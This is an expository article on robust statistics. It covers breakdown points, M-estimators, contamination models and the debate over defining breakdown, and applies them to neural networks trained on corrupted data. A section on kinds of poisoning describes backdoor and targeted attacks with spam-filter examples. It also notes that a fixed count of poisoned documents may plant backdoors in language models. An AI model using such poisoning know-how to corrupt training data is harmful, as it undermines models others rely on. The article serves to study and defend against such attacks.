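# Breakdown points in robust statistics and their application to models trained on corrupted data

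## Estimators, training and corrupted data

Robust statistics studies how far a conclusion can go wrong when part of the data is wrong. One of its central measures is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move an estimate without limit, or to a value defined in advance as useless. Statisticians developed the idea for averages and fitted lines. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it because models now learn from datasets too large for anyone to check, and some contributors to them may want the model to fail.

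### Estimators and outliers

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of something unknown. The estimate may be a number, such as the average of a hundred measurements of a table's length, or a vector, such as the slope and intercept of a line fitted to points. It may also be a function. For example, a training procedure takes in labelled photographs and returns a network that maps any new photograph to a label. Robustness is a property of the rule because it concerns what the rule would have returned if the data had been different.

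An outlier is a point that does not fit the bulk of the data. Suppose five deliveries take 21, 22, 24, 25 and 28 minutes. The mean and the median are both 24. If a clerk types 2800 instead of 28, the mean jumps to 578.4 but the median stays at 24. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) states that a single corrupted point among n, a share of 1/n, can make the error of the mean arbitrarily large.

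The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) give two reasons to doubt the method of deleting outliers and then computing as usual. An analyst often needs a fairly robust estimate already to see which points are odd, and several outliers together can mask one another. The problem is worse with many variables, because outliers can then shift the mean a long way even when nobody could identify them individually, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) points out. If each of d independent variables has a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary point lies about √d from the centre. An adversary who places a share ε of the points at that same distance, all in one direction, moves the mean by about ε√d. With 10,000 variables and 1% of the data corrupted, the mean moves by about one standard deviation, although the corrupted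 points are no further from the centre than ordinary ones.

### Training as M-estimation

The mean and the median come from the same recipe. Take a candidate value, compute for each data point the residual rᵢ (the gap between the observation and what the candidate predicts), pass each residual through a loss function ρ, and add up the results. The estimate is the candidate with the smallest total:

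minimise Σ ρ(rᵢ)

Statisticians call such a rule an M-estimator. The M stands for "maximum likelihood-type", because maximum likelihood is the special case in which ρ is the negative logarithm of a probability density. For the centre t of a list of numbers xᵢ, rᵢ = xᵢ − t. The squared loss ρ(r) = r² then gives the mean, and the absolute loss ρ(r) = |r| gives the median. The Huber loss equals r²/2 when |r| is at most some threshold k, and k|r| − k²/2 when |r| is larger. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, a reprint of a 1964 paper) describes the resulting estimators as intermediaries between the sample mean and the sample median.

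The derivative of ρ is usually written ψ. At the minimum, the values ψ(rᵢ) add up to zero, so ψ(rᵢ) can be read as the pull of point i on the estimate. Under the squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, so a point a million units away pulls a million times as hard as a point one unit away. Under the Huber loss, no pull exceeds k. M-estimation therefore does not guarantee robustness, which depends largely on the choice of ρ.

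Training a neural network has the same form. Let μ(xᵢ, θ) be the prediction of a network with weights θ for the input xᵢ, and let yᵢ be the correct answer. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, write the most common training objective for networks that predict a number as

minimise (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ, θ))²

This is M-estimation with rᵢ = yᵢ − μ(xᵢ, θ) and ρ(r) = r². The factor 1/n changes the value of the minimum but not its location. Classifiers and language models produce probabilities, so their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label or the next word. This loss has no residual rᵢ, but training still minimises a sum of losses L(θ, zᵢ), one for each example zᵢ. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses "M-estimator" in this wide sense, for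 anything that minimises an average loss over a sample. In machine learning the same procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as empirical risk minimisation with neural networks as the candidates.

This common form is why the statistical theory looks applicable to trained models. It also suggests that they inherit the sample mean's weakness. An average loss is a sample mean, which *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) gives as the reason outliers can spoil empirical risk minimisation. Each training step also takes a mean. In the standard procedure, described in Werner's *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (2022), the weights change in proportion to the average of the gradients of the examples in a batch. One example with an enormous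 gradient can dominate that average, as the mistyped delivery time dominated the mean.

The match is only formal, though, and networks lack some of the properties that make the classical cases tractable. A network's loss usually has many minima, whereas the squared loss for a list of numbers has one, and where training ends depends on where it began. Different weights can also describe the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not the predictions, so a large change in the weights isn't necessarily a large error. Ghosh and Jana therefore treat weights as identifiable only up to such symmetries. Researchers have been training networks with robust losses since at least 1996, according to the same paper, but the theory behind most of these methods is incomplete or missing.

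### Three models of corruption

How much corruption an estimator can tolerate depends on what the corruption is allowed to do. Kamath lists causes that include a curator's mistakes, a slightly wrong model and deliberate attack. The formal models assume no motive and use the term "adversary" only because they consider the worst case. Below, P is the distribution one wants to learn about, m is the corrupted count (the number of corrupted points) and ε is the corrupted share (corrupted points divided by all points).

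In Huber's contamination model every data point comes independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where Q may be any distribution whatever. It is as if nature tossed a biased coin before each draw and took the point from Q with probability ε. The corrupted count then varies by chance: among 1,000 points at ε = 5% it will usually lie within about seven of 50. The adversary chooses Q before any data exist. That is already enough to ruin the mean. If P has mean a and Q has mean b, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)a + εb, and a distant enough b takes this anywhere, however small ε is.

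The second model starts from n clean points, D, and lets the adversary add m points z₁, …, zₘ:

D′ = D ∪ {z₁, …, zₘ}, with ε = m/(n + m)

Solving for m gives m = εn/(1 − ε). An adversary facing 950 clean points has to add 50 to make up 5% of the final data, and 950 to make up half of it. Adding points without removing any is the natural model for text collected from the web, where anyone can publish a page and few can remove somebody else's. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, represents the poisoned training set this way. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) notes that this kind of attack is usually called data poisoning in computer security when the adversary inspects the clean sample before adding to it.

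In the third model the adversary looks at all n points, removes a set R of m of them and puts m arbitrary points in their place:

D′ = (D \ R) ∪ {z₁, …, zₘ}, with ε = m/n

Diakonikolas and Kane call this strong contamination. It is the strongest of the three because, as Kamath explains, the adversary sees the actual sample before acting and can remove good points as well as add bad ones. Removing points can let the adversary move an estimate further. For example, the median of 101 sorted numbers is the 51st. Adding twenty very large numbers moves the median to what was the 61st. Replacing the twenty smallest numbers with twenty very large ones moves it to what was the 71st, twice as far with the same number of corrupted points.

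*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) ranks corruption models by how much the adversary knows about the data. The adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, is the strongest. The oblivious adversary, who commits to the corruptions beforehand, is weaker, and Huber's model is weaker again. However, Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any method which withstands an oblivious adversary can also withstand an adaptive one with the same permitted changes, if the method collects a polynomially larger sample and works on a random part of it.

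A polynomially larger sample can still be much larger. In one example, the task is to estimate how many of k possible values a uniform distribution covers while an adversary deletes part of the sample. This takes roughly √k observations against an oblivious adversary and roughly k against an adaptive one, so for a million possible values the requirement rises from about a thousand observations to about a million. The theorem compares adversaries who are permitted the same changes, so it does not make replacing data equivalent to adding it. Diakonikolas and Kane note that even an oblivious adversary who can both add and remove probability mass is strictly stronger than Huber's.

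All three models limit how many points change but not how much each one changes. Werner observes that work on poisoning often allows changes across the whole training set and limits their total size instead. A guarantee that covers a few arbitrarily large changes therefore does not necessarily cover many small ones, so anyone applying a result from one literature to the other has to check which kind of limit it assumes.

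### Kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns, whereas the better-known adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters after training. Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by their aim. A spam filter that learns from the messages its users mark as spam can illustrate each type.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's performance across ordinary inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker puts words from legitimate mail into messages that will be labelled as spam, and the filter starts to give legitimate mail a high spam score. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. For example, it might send one gardening club's newsletter to the spam folder without affecting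 other mail. A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker could plant an odd phrase in training messages labelled as legitimate, so that the filter lets through any message containing that phrase. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

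Indiscriminate poisoning is the attack most similar to classical breakdown, since both make the whole estimate useless. A spam filter with a backdoor, by contrast, may sort ordinary mail as well as a clean filter does, so any measure of failure that averages over ordinary inputs will miss the backdoor.

### Share and count

Classical theory measures corruption by its share, and for good reason. Take n points from a normal distribution with variance 1 and let an adversary replace a share ε of them, with ε below one third. Kamath gives the error of the median, with at least 95% probability, as no more than a constant times

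1/√n + ε

The first term is ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks with more data. The second does not depend on n, so more data with the same corrupted share will not reduce it. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no other estimator can avoid an error of this order, even with unlimited data.

If the number of corrupted documents stays fixed while the data set grows, the corrupted fraction shrinks. Two hundred and fifty corrupted documents are 25% of a thousand documents but 0.000025% of a billion. According to the formula for the median, the first fraction causes a serious error, while the second causes an error more than a hundred times smaller than the sampling noise, ignoring constants. A large volume of clean data would therefore be an excellent defence for an estimator that behaves like the median.

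An attacker's effort, however, tends to depend on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share of the data. Writing 250 web pages takes the same work whether the training set holds a thousand pages or a billion. If some harms need only a fixed number of examples, as experiments with backdoors in language models suggest, then a larger training set does not protect against them, and a threshold stated as a share would badly mislead anyone who relied on it. How much corrupted data makes a trained model fail, and is that amount a share of the data, as it is for the median, or a fixed number of examples?

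## What the breakdown point measures, and why one half is often the limit

A single corrupted point is enough to break the mean, however large the dataset. Breaking the median requires corrupting about half the points, so the number an adversary must corrupt grows in proportion to the data. The breakdown point expresses both requirements as a fraction of the dataset. For a large class of estimators, this fraction cannot exceed one half, and the proof takes only a few lines. The proof relies on a symmetry that averages and fitted lines have but many other estimators lack, and statisticians have disagreed about what breakdown should mean without it.

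Much of that disagreement appeared in one issue of the *Annals of Statistics*. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) examined the concept critically, and six comments on the paper were published with it (Hampel, 2005; Genton and Lucas, 2005; He, 2005; Oja, 2005; Rousseeuw, 2005; Tyler, 2005).

### Hampel's definition and the finite-sample version

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis. The thesis used a linear approximation for the effect of a little contamination, and anyone using it needed to know how far to trust it. Hampel recalls that the simplest indication he could think of was the distance to the nearest pole, the smallest change in the data distribution at which the estimate becomes infinite.

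The published version, in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971), concerns a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size. For a rule T that one can apply to a whole distribution, it comes to this:

ε\*(T, P) = sup { ε : one compact set K contains T(Q) for every Q within distance ε of P }

P is the distribution of the clean data and Q that of the corrupted data. K must be closed and bounded, and it cannot contain every possible estimate. If the estimate can be any real number, K can be an interval such as −1000 to 1000, and breakdown means that the estimate can leave every such interval. Hampel measured how far apart P and Q are by the Prokhorov distance, which is at most ε if P can be turned into Q by moving a share ε of the probability anywhere and the rest by no more than ε. It therefore covers both gross errors and rounding. Simpler notions are often enough,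 and Hampel accepts that Huber's contamination model captures the most important deviations.

Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. An adversary replaces m of the n points in a sample x, which produces a sample y. If D is the distance between two estimates, the definition is

ε\*(T, x) = (1/n) · min { m : sup D(T(x), T(y)) = ∞ }

where the supremum runs over every y that differs from x in at most m points. In words, find the smallest number of replacements that can send the estimate as far away as the adversary likes, and divide by n.

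The sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has a mean and median of 4. Changing the 6 to 6000 leaves the median at 4 but moves the mean to 1202.8, and a larger number would move it further. The mean therefore breaks at m = 1 and has breakdown point 1/5. Two replacements can move the median, but not far. If the adversary turns the 2 and the 3 into huge numbers, the median becomes 6, the largest clean value. With three replacements, most of the points are corrupted, so the middle value can be one of them and the adversary can make the median as large as they like. The median's breakdown point here is 3/5. For n points, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give it as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is exactly one half for even n and slightly more for odd n. The mean's breakdown point, 1/n, tends to zero as the sample grows.

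Some authors report the largest share of corrupted points that an estimator can tolerate, rather than the smallest share that breaks it. Both *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) and a set of lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), use this convention, under which the median of five numbers has a breakdown point of 2/5 and the mean has one of 0. The breakdown point also depends on how the data can be corrupted. An adversary who can only add points to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 must add five to break the median, a share of 5/10. These differences disappear in large samples.

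Other estimators have breakdown points between those of the mean and the median. If an estimator reports the jth smallest of n numbers, an adversary can break it by sending j of them towards minus infinity or n − j + 1 towards plus infinity, whichever is fewer. For example, if a delivery company publishes the 90th smallest of 100 delivery times, falsifying 11 of them can make the published figure arbitrarily large.

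M-estimators that bound each point's pull on the estimate have the same breakdown point as the median. The lecture notes prove this for any symmetric ψ that never decreases, including that of the Huber loss. Suppose a candidate estimate lies far above all the clean points. Each clean point then pulls it down with nearly the maximum force ψ allows, and no corrupted point can pull it up with more than that maximum. If most points are clean, the downward pull is stronger, so the candidate cannot minimize the loss.

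### Large errors before breakdown

The breakdown point marks the share at which the error becomes unlimited, but gives no information about the error at smaller shares. Statisticians describe that with the maximum bias, the largest error that a given corrupted share can cause. Under Huber's contamination model it is

b(ε) = sup | T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P) |

where the supremum runs over all contaminating distributions Q. As *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) puts it, the breakdown point is the smallest ε at which the maximum bias is infinite.

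For the median and a standard normal P, the worst contamination lies far out on one side, say the right. The median of the mixture is the value t with half of the total probability below it. Only clean probability lies below t, so (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. Solving for t gives

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

Corruption can shift the median by up to about 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.43 at 25% and 0.97 at 40%. At 40% the median has not broken down, but it can be larger than five sixths of the clean data.

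The error still grows slowly as the contaminated fraction ε approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives its order as the square root of log(1/(1 − 2ε)). The exact formula gives a maximum bias of 2.06 at 49% contamination and only about 2.9 at 49.9%.

A rule is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. Huber proved in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all such rules. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) cites this result as showing that the median is optimal in the worst case.

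With many variables, an estimator can have a high breakdown point and still have a large maximum bias, as *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* also notes. For example, the breakdown point is still one half when the median is taken separately for each of 10,000 independent standard normal variables. But an adversary who controls 10% of the data can place those points far out in every coordinate at once, which shifts each median by 0.14. The combined estimate is then 0.14 × √10,000, or 14 standard deviations, from the true centre.

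The influence function deals with the opposite extreme, very small amounts of corruption. Put a share ε of the data at a single value x, divide the resulting change in the estimate by ε, and let ε shrink to zero:

IF(x) = lim [ T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P) ] / ε

Here δₓ is the distribution that places all its probability on x. For the mean, IF(x) is x minus the mean of P, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median of a standard normal distribution it is about 1.25 for every x to the right of the centre and −1.25 for every x to the left, so an outlier at a billion has the same effect as one at 3. Multiplying 1.25 by ε gives a straight-line forecast of the median's maximum bias:

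| Corrupted share | Maximum bias of the median | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |
| 50% | unlimited | 0.63 |

Hampel's rule of thumb is that such forecasts are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, a quarter and half of the breakdown point are 12.5% and 25%, and at 25% the forecast is more than a quarter too low. The breakdown point was meant to warn of this loss of accuracy, and the maximum bias, which is more complicated, connects the forecasts to the breakdown point.

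### The shift argument

Translation equivariance is a natural requirement for an estimate of location. If every delivery takes ten minutes longer, the estimated typical delivery time should rise by ten minutes. This requirement alone caps the breakdown point at one half.

Let T be any translation-equivariant rule and take the sample 2, 3, 4, 5. An adversary who may replace two points can add 1000 to the last two, which gives sample A: 2, 3, 1004, 1005. The adversary could instead subtract 1000 from the first two, which gives sample B: −998, −997, 4, 5. Every number in A is 1000 more than the matching number in B, so T(A) = T(B) + 1000. Two estimates that are 1000 apart cannot both be less than 500 from the original estimate, so at least one of the attacks moves the estimate by 500 or more. The adversary can use any number in place of 1000.

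Oja writes the argument in one line for a sample of size n = 2k:

T(x₁ + c, …, xₖ + c, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ) − T(x₁, …, xₖ, xₖ₊₁ − c, …, xₙ − c) = c

The argument does not depend on how T is computed, so T may be a formula or a program that runs for a week. Sample A could be the clean pair 2, 3 with two outliers or the clean pair 1004, 1005 with two outliers, and a rule that treats shifted data alike has no basis for favoring either. With an odd number of points, such as five, the adversary shifts three. Sample A then differs from the original in three points and sample B in two, and the same reasoning shows that three replacements are always enough to make T break down. The limit is therefore ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, which the median achieves.

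The adversary has to build a copy of the clean data about as large as what remains of the original. More clean data therefore requires a larger copy, which is why the limit is a fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of points.

The copy also has to be exact, and Davies and Gather give a small example of how much depends on this. Consider the sample

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

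As λ grows, every translation-equivariant rule breaks down. If 1.5 + λ is changed to 1.51 + λ, however, a rule that searches for three points in the pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, wherever they lie, will find the original three and stay with them. The median breaks down in both cases, so equivariance alone cannot explain its behaviour. Rousseeuw sees this as less of a problem, because breakdown is a worst-case concept and one bad sample is enough to establish the limit. A different property explains why the median also breaks down on the altered sample. If no observation moves by more than δ, the median moves by no more than δ, so a change of 0.01 cannot prevent breakdown.

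The example matters in practice when clean data have a recognisable shape. In computer vision, the clean data may be a few points close to a line, which may be detectable even if 99% of the data are noise. Tyler connects this with redescending M-estimators, in which a point's influence ψ falls back to zero when the point is far away. Only a tight cluster of bad points can break such an estimator, so bad points that are more spread out than the good ones cannot break it even when they are in the majority.

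Tyler simulated data with 80% of points from a standard normal distribution and 20% from a narrow one centred on 5 with standard deviation 0.1. When the loss was tuned so that only close neighbours counted, the estimate landed on the narrow cluster. The estimate would follow that cluster to infinity, which is breakdown by definition. But Tyler doubts the result is meaningless, because a tight cluster may be what the analyst is looking for. One half is thus the limit against an adversary who knows the clean data well enough to imitate them, rather than a general limit on how much noise a method can tolerate.

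### The general bound

Davies and Gather extend the argument from shifts to other transformations. Let G be a group of transformations of the data, that is, a collection in which any two can be combined and any one undone. A rule is equivariant under G if transforming the data transforms the estimate in the matching way. Some transformations, applied over and over, carry every estimate arbitrarily far from where it began. Adding 1 has this effect and changing the sign does not. If G contains at least one transformation of the far-carrying kind, every equivariant rule satisfies

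ε\*(T, P) ≤ (1 − Δ(P))/2

where Δ(P) is the largest share of the data that some far-carrying transformation leaves exactly in place. The adversary has no need to corrupt those points, since they look the same in the original and in the copy. It is enough to move half of the others. A shift leaves no point in place, so for estimates of location Δ(P) = 0 and the bound is one half.

Δ(P) can be large when fitting a line. Suppose we want to estimate b in the model y = bx, and two thirds of the observations have x = 0. Adding ax to every y should raise the estimate of b by a, but it does not change the observations at x = 0. Hence Δ(P) = 2/3, and no equivariant rule can have a breakdown point above 1/6. Only the other third of the data carries information about the slope, and an adversary needs to corrupt only half of that third.

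Tied observations have a similar effect on estimates of spread. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the observations from their own median. Davies and Gather compute it for eleven observations:

1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9

Five of the eleven observations equal 1.3. If the 1.0 becomes 1.3, six are equal and the median absolute deviation (MAD) drops to zero. Statisticians count this as breakdown because they often divide by the spread. Changing one observation is enough to cause it, so the MAD's breakdown point for this sample is 1/11. The general upper bound for the sample is 3/11, which a modified version of the MAD attains. If all eleven observations had been different, the ordinary MAD's breakdown point would have been 5/11. Rounded data often contain ties, so a breakdown point quoted for a method may not hold for a particular dataset.

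With several variables, one may want an estimate of location to follow rotations, stretches and shears as well as shifts, a property called affine equivariance. For some data sets, no such estimate can have a breakdown point of one half. The points (0, 1), (0, −1) and (√3, 0) form an equilateral triangle, so by symmetry every affine-equivariant rule must return its centre, (1/√3, 0). Moving the third point to (η√3, 0) stretches the triangle by a factor of η along the first axis, so the estimate must move to (η/√3, 0), which goes to infinity with η. Corrupting one point out of three is therefore enough to make the estimate break down, and in k dimensions the same construction needs one out of k + 1.

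Other samples allow a breakdown point of one half under affine equivariance. However, Rousseeuw proved that in two or more dimensions, a rule that reaches the full translation bound on typical samples would sometimes have to give an estimate arbitrarily close to a corner of the data cloud or outside it, which is odd for a robust estimate. Hampel would rather give up exact equivariance. Gross errors often affect a single coordinate, and such errors lack this symmetry too.

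### Rules that never break

Without equivariance the limit disappears. A rule that returns 75 whatever the data has breakdown point 1, because nothing can move it. One might hope to exclude such rules by demanding consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as clean data accumulate. A referee of *Breakdown and Groups* suggested a test case, the model y = bx with two thirds of the observations at x = 0, in which the task was to find a consistent estimator with a breakdown point above 1/3. Davies and Gather answered with clipped least squares:

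T = max{ −n, min{ n, T_LS } }

Suppose we clip T_LS, the ordinary least-squares slope, to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of observations. For a given sample size, no corruption can send the result to infinity, so the breakdown point is 1. The clipped estimator is also consistent, because on clean data the least-squares slope settles near the true slope b, and the clipping has no effect once n is well above |b|.

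In practice the rule offers hardly any protection. With 1,000 observations, a single corrupted one can move the estimated slope from 2 to 1,000. According to He, such a construction violates the spirit of a high-breakdown estimator, and Hampel objects that it plays with asymptotics. Davies and Gather do not recommend it either, but use it to show that consistency is too weak a condition. As they explain in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Davies and Gather, 2005), consistency restricts a rule only at and very near the distributions in the assumed model, so its designer can define it freely everywhere else. Equivariance links distributions that lie far apart, so the designer cannot adjust the rule at one distribution without changing it at others.

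Some bounded rules are sensible. An estimate of a patient's body temperature can be restricted to the narrow range found in living people, which brings its breakdown point to 1. An error of four degrees is still dangerous, but it doesn't count as breakdown if the definition requires the error to be unbounded. One could instead choose a finite error in advance and count anything larger as breakdown, but the breakdown point would then depend on the number chosen. The definition would lose what Davies and Gather regard as an essential part of its simplicity.

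### Estimates with a limited range

Corruption cannot make the error infinite when the quantity being estimated is bounded. A correlation, for example, lies between −1 and 1, and the angle between two directions is at most 180 degrees. Estimates of such quantities never break down unless breakdown is defined as something other than infinite error.

Genton and Lucas propose that an estimator has broken down when it no longer carries information about the clean data. Their main example is a time series in which each value equals θ times the previous one plus noise of variance 1, with θ between −1 and 1. If outliers of size ζ, half of them positive and half negative, hit a share p of the observations, the least-squares estimate of θ tends in large samples to

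θ / (1 + p(1 − θ²)ζ²)

For θ = 0.9 and p = 5%, outliers of size 20 bring the estimate down to 0.19, and outliers of size 100 bring it to about 0.01. As the outliers grow, the estimate approaches zero, the middle of its range, whatever the value of θ. Genton and Lucas therefore consider the set of values that the estimate can still take as the clean data vary, and say that it breaks down when this set shrinks to isolated points. By their definition, one outlier breaks clipped least squares, since a large enough outlier leaves only the values n and −n. Two robust regression methods that both have a breakdown point of 50% in simple regression also differ under this definition when applied to the time series, where one has a breakdown point of 22.1% and the other 50%.

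Oja discusses a similar case, a statistic that measures the skewness of a sample. When one observation goes to infinity, the statistic tends to (n − 2)²/(n − 1), which is about 7.1 for ten observations, whatever the values of the other nine. Oja asks whether this counts as breakdown and sets out four possible definitions. Under one of them, an estimator has broken down when the set of values that the adversary can produce no longer depends on the clean data.

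Tyler suggests counting a statistic as broken when corruption can drive it to the boundary of its possible values. A constant then has breakdown point 0, which fits the intuition that it conveys nothing, and the clipped estimator is no longer a counterexample. Tyler also raises a case with no boundary, the first principal component, which is the direction in which data vary most. One outlier can turn the ordinary version to almost any direction, but the error is finite because it cannot exceed a right angle.

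Davies and Gather reject Genton and Lucas's definition, which is based on information. In their rejoinder they argue that breakdown means a ruinous downfall, and that ruin depends on how far an estimate is from where it should be. Their example is German insurance companies, which must use life expectancies set by law. If the law set 75 years for every man, the companies would be using a constant, which has breakdown point 0 under Genton and Lucas's definition. They would notice the effect but survive it. A value of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from how long their customers actually live.

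A further technical objection is that a negligible change to the clipped estimator can raise its breakdown point under the information definition from 1/n to 1. Adding the average of sin(x), divided by n, does this because the result then varies slightly with the clean data again. Genton and Lucas had already conceded that such finite-sample counterexamples exist, though they described them as increasingly contrived.

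Hampel opposes Davies and Gather for a different reason, which is that the original definition had nothing to do with equivariance. He required its compact set K to be smaller than the whole range of estimates because he was thinking of correlations. In an unpublished 1978 thesis, Yves-Laurent Grize worked out breakdown points for rank correlations, which measure how consistently one variable rises with another using only the order of the observations. In one situation they were 0.29 for Kendall's version, 0.25 for the quadrant correlation and 0.21 for Spearman's. The values changed with the distribution and with how distance was measured, and Hampel admits he was disappointed at first that the results were not simpler.

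In response, Davies and Gather's rejoinder describes an experiment in which they took 20 points with a Spearman correlation of −0.332 and moved them one at a time onto a rising curve. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen. At every stage the value was reasonable for the current data, and no single move changed it much. For comparison, they took 20 numbers from a standard normal distribution and tried to raise the median to 100, which requires moving observations about 200 units to the right. The median was still near zero after nine moves, and the tenth took it to about 100. Davies and Gather call the median's jump a breakdown, but not the gradual change in the correlation. They accept that "breakdown" seems reasonable for the ordinary linear correlation, which a single distant outlier can drive to 1, though they say "discontinuity" might describe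 that case better.

Their contrast is real, but the lack of a jump does not make the drift harmless. An analyst who reports a correlation of 0.878 where the clean data give −0.332 has the sign wrong. What the drift lacks is a natural threshold, so somebody has to decide which value counts as useless. The mathematics can accommodate any such decision. If θ₀ is the useless value and D\* an ordinary distance, Davies and Gather define a new distance

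D(θ₁, θ₂) = | 1/D\*(θ₁, θ₀) − 1/D\*(θ₂, θ₀) |

which becomes infinite as θ₂ approaches θ₀. The standard definition of breakdown then applies without change.

The limit of one half does not carry over to settings without a suitable group of transformations. There, the argument in the rejoinder gives only the weaker bound 1 − Δ(P), where Δ(P) is now the largest share of the data that already lies in an arrangement at which the rule fails. In the experiment with 20 points, six lay on a rising curve at the start, so the other fourteen, or 70%, had to move. Equivariance would halve the bound, because an adversary who controls far less than all the data can produce two corrupted samples that are shifted copies of each other, and the rule must fail on at least one of them.

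A different symmetry occasionally restores the limit of one half. In *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, Davies and Gather consider estimates of direction, such as the average wind direction, and say that an estimate breaks down when it becomes undefined. Rotating half of the probability by 180 degrees makes every direction as likely as its opposite. This leaves no average direction to estimate, so no rule can have a breakdown point above one half. If the clean directions are widely scattered, corrupting a much smaller share of the probability is enough to cause breakdown.

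Many models have no symmetry of this kind. In logistic regression, for example, Davies and Gather found a reasonable estimator with a breakdown point close to 1. In He's view, a classification tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can fairly be said to have broken down when it does no better than a random guess, but it is not at all obvious how to construct the tree with the highest possible breakdown point.

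## Regression estimators with a high breakdown point

Line fitting has a symmetry that limits the breakdown point to one half. Statisticians did not find regression estimators that come close to this limit until the 1980s. Limiting each point's pull is enough to protect an estimate of the centre of a list of numbers, but a single point with unusual inputs can still move a fitted line arbitrarily far.

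### M-estimators of location

M-estimators of location whose ψ is bounded and never decreases share the median's breakdown point of 1/2. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that the same holds for redescending estimators if ρ grows without bound, as the Cauchy loss log(1 + r²) does.

If ρ levels off at a maximum ρ_max, the breakdown point is typically a little below 1/2 and depends on the sample. To see why, take h clean points and let an adversary add k bad ones, all at the same distant place. An estimate that stays with the clean points has a total loss of

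Σ ρ(rᵢ) + k·ρ_max

where the sum runs over the clean points. An estimate that moves to the bad points has a loss of h·ρ_max. Moving becomes the cheaper option once k exceeds

A = h − Σ ρ(rᵢ)/ρ_max

so the breakdown point is ⌈A⌉/(h + ⌈A⌉), where the brackets mean rounding up. Clean points that scatter widely already have a high loss, and fewer bad points are then enough to outbid them.

The most common bounded loss is Tukey's biweight,

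ρ(r) = (c²/6)·{1 − (1 − r²/c²)³} for |r| ≤ c, and c²/6 beyond

With c = 4.685 and clean data from a standard normal distribution, the average loss of a clean point is about 12% of the maximum, and the breakdown point is about 47%. With c = 1.547, the average loss is 50% of the maximum, and the breakdown point drops to one third. Li and Zhang (1998), in *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators*, proved that these breakdown points, which depend on the sample, are approximately normally distributed in large samples.

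In practice, one divides the residuals by an estimate of their spread before applying ρ. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, show that a redescending estimator tolerates more outliers if the spread is overestimated and fewer if it is underestimated. They also show that when the outliers lie on one side, the median and the Huber estimator stay bounded but do not converge to the true centre, however large the sample. The biweight estimator has a slightly lower breakdown point, but it does converge if the outliers are few enough and lie far enough away to have no influence on it.

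### Leverage

In linear regression each observation consists of an output yᵢ and a list xᵢ of p inputs, one of which is usually the constant 1 for the intercept. The model is yᵢ = xᵢ′β + error, where β contains the p coefficients. An M-estimator of β satisfies

Σ ψ(rᵢ)·xᵢ = 0

The pull of a point is now ψ(rᵢ) multiplied by xᵢ. Bounding ψ bounds the first factor and leaves the second free.

Suppose ten clean observations lie on y = 2x at x = 1, 2, …, 10, and an adversary adds an eleventh at x = 60 and y = −6000. We fit y = bx with the Huber loss, whose derivative ψ is capped at k in absolute value. The fitted b makes the sum of xψ(y − bx) over all eleven points zero. The ten clean points contribute at most (1 + 2 + … + 10)k = 55k to this sum in absolute value, so the bad point must contribute less than its maximum of 60k. Its residual is therefore smaller than k, and the slope of the fitted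 line is close to −100. Reducing the weight of large residuals gives no protection here because the clean points have the large residuals after the fit.

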